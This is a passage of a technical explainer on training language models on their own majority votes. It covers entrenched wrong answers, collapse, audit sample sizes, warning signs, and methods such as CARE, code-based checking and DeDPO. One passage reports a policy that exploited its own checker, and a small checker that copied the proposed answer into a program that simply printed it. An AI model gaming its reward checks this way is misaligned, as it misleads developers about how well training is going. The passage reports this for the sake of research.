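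The method also stores a model's answers to a question when they first become unanimous. If a later vote on that question picks a different answer, training returns to the stored ones. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3 to 58.4 per cent, but it could also entrench errors. If the model once wrongly answered Saskatoon in every sample and later began to favour Regina, training would push it back towards Saskatoon.

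PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Its advantage was sometimes large. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.7 per cent, against 46.4 for the best alternative and 53.6 before training. PC-Dr.DPO needs 32 samples per question, as do the two voting methods in the comparison.

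In one of the shared failures, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the AIME 2025 problems. Almost all of its majority labels were wrong from the start. During training, the most common answer's share of the vote rose towards 100 per cent, while accuracy fell to zero. A rule that treats large majorities as evidence of correctness would have rated these labels as more and more reliable.

The same paper concludes that a stable wrong majority generally cannot be identified without outside information. The reasoning applies to every safeguard in this section. Suppose a model outputs Saskatoon in 90 per cent of its samples, and there are two possible worlds that differ only in which city is the capital. The samples, their probabilities, the model's verdicts and its answers to reworded questions are the same in both worlds. Any rule based on them that rejects Saskatoon where it is wrong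 must also reject it where it is right. A developer who knew how often the model is wrong about capitals that are not the largest city could choose between the two worlds, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

Self-training can still sometimes correct a wrong majority through what the model learns from other questions. Some models trained with PC-Dr.DPO solved problems that their original majority had got wrong. But without outside information, the developer cannot tell these corrections from cases where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

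## How much outside evidence is needed, and where should it go?

A developer can use gold labels to measure the model, to train it, or both. The number of labels needed depends on the task. For a question like the capital of Saskatchewan, one gold answer is enough to grade every sample the model will ever produce. For essays or advice, someone has to judge each new answer, so measuring the model again takes as many new labels as the first time.

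### How many answers to audit

An audit compares the model's own labels with gold labels on a sample of its answers. The rate at which the model's scores agree with a trusted judge's, called self-reward fidelity, can fall as the policy changes, so the answers should come from the current policy. The audited questions should also stay out of training, or the model will do better on them than on other questions.

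If the true rate of agreement is $p$ and the audit covers $n$ random answers, the 95 per cent margin of error $w$ and the sample size it requires are

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

Measuring an agreement rate of 80 per cent to within 2.5 points takes $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.000625$, or about 980 answers. A margin of 5 points takes about 250, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 6,000. Changes are harder to measure, because the difference between two separate audits of 980 answers each has a margin of 3.5 points.

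Smaller audits can still be useful. In the safety experiments by Zhu and colleagues, one model improved when its fidelity started at 85 per cent and got worse when it started at 72 per cent. An audit of 150 answers, with a margin of about 6 points, would usually distinguish the two. But even 980 answers can be too few to estimate how often the judge wrongly approves unsafe answers. If 90 per cent of the answers are safe, the audit includes only about 98 unsafe ones, and the estimate has a margin of up to 10 points.

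Confident errors are also rare in a random sample, so a developer should audit more of the confident answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers about capitals, 500 had a confidence of 0.95, and 25 of those were wrong for the same reason. A random audit of 100 answers has a 46 per cent chance of including at least three of these errors, which might be enough to notice the pattern. If all 100 come from the confident half, the chance is 91 per cent. To estimate overall accuracy from an audit that oversamples confident answers, the developer weights each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. For instance, if 60 per cent of answers are confident, and 95 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others are right, overall accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 81$ per cent.

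### Warning signs that need no labels

Between audits, a developer can track entropy, KL divergence and the model's own reward at every step. These measures are most useful if they change before accuracy falls, because a collapsed model may not recover. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that collapsed when they received an extra reward for accurate predictions. Neither another 120 training steps nor phasing out the extra reward reversed the collapse.

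The same paper tested a warning rule that combined falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and near-maximum length. After being calibrated on four collapses, the rule flagged three others 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, puts most warnings 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends watching for a steady fall in entropy, a sudden rise in KL divergence, and rewards within a group becoming almost identical.

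Neither source is about training on votes. In the voting run by Shafayat and colleagues, self-reward and KL divergence jumped at the same time as accuracy fell, too late to prevent the fall. A study by He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster with votes than with gold labels, even while accuracy was improving. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest early sign in a voting run, a steady decline in the accuracy of the majority labels before the model's performance dropped sharply. Measuring that decline required gold labels.

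| Sign | Timing relative to the fall in accuracy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | Before, in runs with other rewards | It also falls while accuracy is rising |
| Rising vote share | Throughout training | It approaches 100 per cent in stable runs on small datasets |
| Jump in self-reward or KL divergence | At the same time | It comes too late |
| Same answer to many questions | No measured lead | The model can collapse in other ways |
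| Falling accuracy of majority labels | Before | It requires gold labels |

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why models drift towards one answer for every question when the training set is large. With $N$ questions, parameters specific to one question receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while a parameter that shifts every answer receives signal from all of them. A larger training set therefore gives a shared shift more time to grow before the individual questions settle. In a simplified model with two possible answers and three samples per vote, collapse begins at about

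$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \,\ln(0.096/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the starting probability of each question's favoured answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is about 370 questions at $p = 0.6$ and 1,900 at $p = 0.7$. Above $p = 0.79$ the model never collapses.

These thresholds can't be relied on to choose a safe dataset size, because a version of the theory underestimated collapse in a small Transformer. They do give a reason to check how much the answers vary across questions, though that check can also miss a collapse. When Ding rewarded the Transformer for varied answers, it drifted in another shared direction and still lost accuracy.

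### Early stopping and the Model Collapse Step

A small validation set with gold labels can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 174, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. That checkpoint was also close to the best on the other test sets, because accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all of them. This safeguard against collapse needs very few labels, but the chosen checkpoint keeps any errors that training had entrenched by then.

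In the same study, training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and gave results comparable to gold-label training on the full set. Choosing the easy problems by the size of the majority vote worked about as well as choosing them with gold labels, so a developer with few labels shouldn't use them to find easy problems.

The Model Collapse Step, the earlier measure of how well a model suits reinforcement learning, is the first step of a voting run at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards are correct. He et al. measured it for seven models from three families and compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 after training on gold labels. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the measure predicted gains at least as well as the usual test, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one. Measuring the collapse step took 1.19 billion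 tokens, against 6.66 billion for training all seven models on gold labels.

The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests, because much of the correlation could come from the difference between the three models that collapsed by step 22 and the four that collapsed between steps 112 and 195. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no gold labels, although they determine whether a reward is correct by comparing it with the gold reward. A developer could probably manage with a few dozen gold answers per check, since a fall to nearly zero is easy to see.

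### Which questions to send for labels

Labels for training do most good on questions where they would change the update. Wang and colleagues measure this with the corrective advantage gap, the distance between the GRPO advantages that gold and majority labels would give the same answers:

$$s = \lVert A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert_2$$

The table gives the gap for several possible groups of eight answers to the Saskatchewan question, along with the entropy of the answers, a common measure of uncertainty.

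| Eight sampled answers | Entropy | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Regina, 2 Saskatoon, 2 Moose Jaw | 1.04 | 0 |
| 4 Saskatoon, 3 Regina, 1 Moose Jaw | 0.97 | 5.33 |
| 6 Saskatoon, 1 Regina, 1 Moose Jaw | 0.74 | 5.14 |
| 7 Saskatoon, 1 Regina | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| 8 Saskatoon | 0 | 0 |

A developer who requests gold labels for the most uncertain questions first would start with the top row, where the majority is already right and a label changes nothing. The fourth row would come near the end, although training on the majority vote there pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from training on the gold label. In the last row, all eight samples give the same wrong answer, so both measures are zero and neither label would produce an update. Finding that error requires an audit that includes unanimous answers.

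The gap can't be calculated without the gold label, so CARE, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the distribution of votes. They are trained on gold labels as the labels arrive. One predicts whether the majority answer is right. The other estimates how many of the minority answers are right, which determines the gap when the majority is wrong.

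The main experiments used gold labels for the 20 per cent of questions with the largest predicted gaps and majority labels for the 10 to 25 per cent with the most reliable votes, and left the rest out of the update. The other methods in the table also used gold labels for 20 per cent of questions, but used majority labels for all the others. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

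| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20 per cent gold, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20 per cent gold, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20 per cent gold, lowest answer probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20 per cent gold, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
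| All gold | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Gold labels for a fifth of the questions made almost no difference when the developer chose the questions at random or by uncertainty, and those runs still collapsed. CARE's runs were stable, but much of its advantage may come from discarding doubtful votes. The random and uncertainty-based methods did better when Wang and colleagues dropped the majority labels and trained only on the fifth with gold labels. On a set of logic puzzles, CARE with the 1.7-billion-parameter model used no majority labels and reached 21.0 per cent accuracy, about the same as the 20.9 per cent from gold labels for every question.

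The choice of questions mattered even when every method could pick only questions whose majority answer was wrong. In this separate comparison, selection by the true gap gave the largest improvement, while the other methods' runs still collapsed.

These results don't establish 20 per cent as a general threshold. It was enough for CARE on these tasks, and with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 40 per cent matched full labelling. Labelling 20 per cent of the DAPO set also requires about 3,500 gold answers per pass, which is not a small number.

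### Checks by running code

For some questions, a program can supply the outside evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a second model translate each sampled solution into Python, ran the program and compared its output with the solution's answer. If they matched, that solution's vote counted $\omega$ times, usually with $\omega = 5$. The label is the answer with the most weighted votes:

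$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 + (\omega-1)\,v_i\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if solution $i$ passes the check and 0 otherwise. Suppose five of eight solutions end in a wrong answer and three in the right one. If two of the right ones pass, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 5. If two of the wrong ones pass as well, it loses by 11 to 13.

Such mistakes are common because the second model may write the wrong program. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the check was right about only 73 per cent of solutions, which explains why giving verified solutions more weight worked better than discarding the rest.

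Wrong majorities were much more common on harder tests. Weighted voting changed the winning answer on 5.4 per cent of AIME 2024 questions, 10.8 per cent of AMC questions and 12.9 per cent of MATH-500 questions. Training on the weighted votes beat training on ordinary votes in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent on AIME, equivalent to 1.5 of the 30 questions, and from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent on MATH-500.

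Running the code accounted for about half of that AIME gain, since a second model that judged solutions without running anything reached 18.3 per cent. Using a separate model as the checker also seems to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7 per cent when it wrote the checking programs itself, although two other models lost little by checking themselves. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was lower than with ordinary votes, and the checker often copied the proposed answer into a program that simply printed it.

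Checks of this kind suit tasks where an answer is easier to verify than to find. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models learned to build arithmetic expressions that equal a target number, and each model checked its own expressions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy exploited the checker, then recovered while true performance kept rising. A single bad audit therefore doesn't prove that a run has failed. Arithmetic can't show that Regina is the capital of Saskatchewan, so a program would have to look that up in a trusted source.

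### Correcting cheap labels with a gold sample

The methods so far replace or discard doubtful labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, instead keep a cheap label for every preference pair and use a gold subset to correct the average error. Let $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ be the policy's probability that the first answer in pair $i$ is better. The gold label $z_i$ is 1 if it is better and 0 if not, $\hat z_i$ is the cheap label, and $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. With $n$ pairs, of which $n_g$ have gold labels, the loss is

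$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, \hat z_i) + \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in \text{gold}} \big[\ell(p_i, z_i) - \ell(p_i, \hat z_i)\big]$$

The first sum trains on the labels $\hat z_i$. The second estimates how much those labels distort the loss and subtracts it. Since $\ell$ is linear in the label, this is equivalent to training each gold-labelled pair towards the target $\hat z_i + \frac{n}{n_g}(z_i - \hat z_i)$.

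For example, suppose a quarter of 5,000 pairs have gold labels, and the cheap labels are wrong on 500 pairs, all favouring the largest city over the true capital. About 125 of those 500 will have gold labels. If the correct label is 1 and the cheap one is 0, the training targets are as follows.

| Method | 125 pairs with gold labels | 375 pairs without | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels where available, cheap labels elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
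| DeDPO | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Gold labels for every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing the labels still teaches the model the wrong rule, because three quarters of the relevant pairs support it. DeDPO restores the correct average. But a model that memorizes individual pairs could undo this correction, because a probability can't reach a target of 4, so training would keep increasing the margin on those pairs. The paper's convergence theorem therefore assumes that margins are bounded.

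The correction is unbiased under two conditions. First, the gold pairs must be a random sample of all the pairs, or the developer must know each pair's chance of selection and weight it to match. Pairs that CARE picks by a fixed ranking would not qualify. Second, the model-generated labels must come from a model that did not train on the same gold labels. Otherwise they will match the gold labels on those pairs, and the correction will shrink towards zero while errors remain on the other pairs. Self-training usually breaks this second condition. Using one part of the gold set for training and the other for the correction would fix this, but leaves fewer labels for each.

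An unbiased correction can also be inaccurate on rare errors. If only ten pairs in the pool involve a particular mistake, there is a 6 per cent chance that none of them is in the gold quarter and the correction therefore misses that mistake.

Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on image generators, not language models. They used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from a vision-language model that agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. On PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, the larger generator scored 22.83 with DeDPO, close to the 22.84 it scored with 5,000 human labels. It scored 22.61 when the human and model labels were mixed without DeDPO, and 22.57 with the 1,250 human labels alone. When the model labels came from the generator itself, DeDPO improved on mixing by only 0.02. The smaller generator gained as much from a labeller that was correct about half the time as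 from the better one, so some of its gain probably didn't come from information in the labels.

### A plan for 2,000 gold answers

Suppose a developer has 6,000 factual questions, samples eight answers to each, and can pay for 2,000 gold answers. The developer should first use a program or a trusted database to check the questions that either can settle. The developer could then divide the budget for the rest as follows.

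| Gold answers | Which questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Random, never used in training | Overall accuracy and early stopping |
| 300 | Random among those with at least seven matching answers, never used in training | Finding confident errors |
| 300 | Random | Training, and teaching a classifier which votes are wrong |
| 700 | Largest predicted corrective advantage gap | Training |
| 300 | Undecided at the start | Kinds of error that the audit finds |

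The 400 random questions measure an accuracy of 80 per cent to within 4 points. If 60 per cent of all questions have at least seven matching answers, the two held-out sets contain about 540 such questions. That gives a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least three examples of a mistake that affects one confident answer in a hundred.

Scoring the 700 held-out questions again takes only computing time, so the developer can do it often, and immediately if entropy drops or the answers become less varied. If overall accuracy falls at two checks in a row, or errors among the confident answers increase, the developer should return to the best earlier checkpoint. Of the questions without gold answers, only the quarter or so with the most reliable votes should stay in training.

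If the audit shows that the model keeps naming the largest city as the capital, 200 of the reserved labels could go to training questions where the capital isn't the largest city, and 100 to a separate test. GRPO can't use the gold answer when all eight samples are wrong, so these training questions need preference pairs with the true capital as the chosen answer. The 1,000 to 1,200 training labels would cover roughly a fifth of the questions available for training. That share worked for CARE, but CARE's classifiers had about three times as many examples to learn from.

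The plan would not work for essays, because scoring 700 new answers after each of four rounds would take 2,800 judgements. Auditing 150 answers before training and after each round would take 750. Audits of this size are large enough to catch a fall in agreement from 85 to 72 per cent, but they could miss a decline of two or three points per round until the damage had built up.
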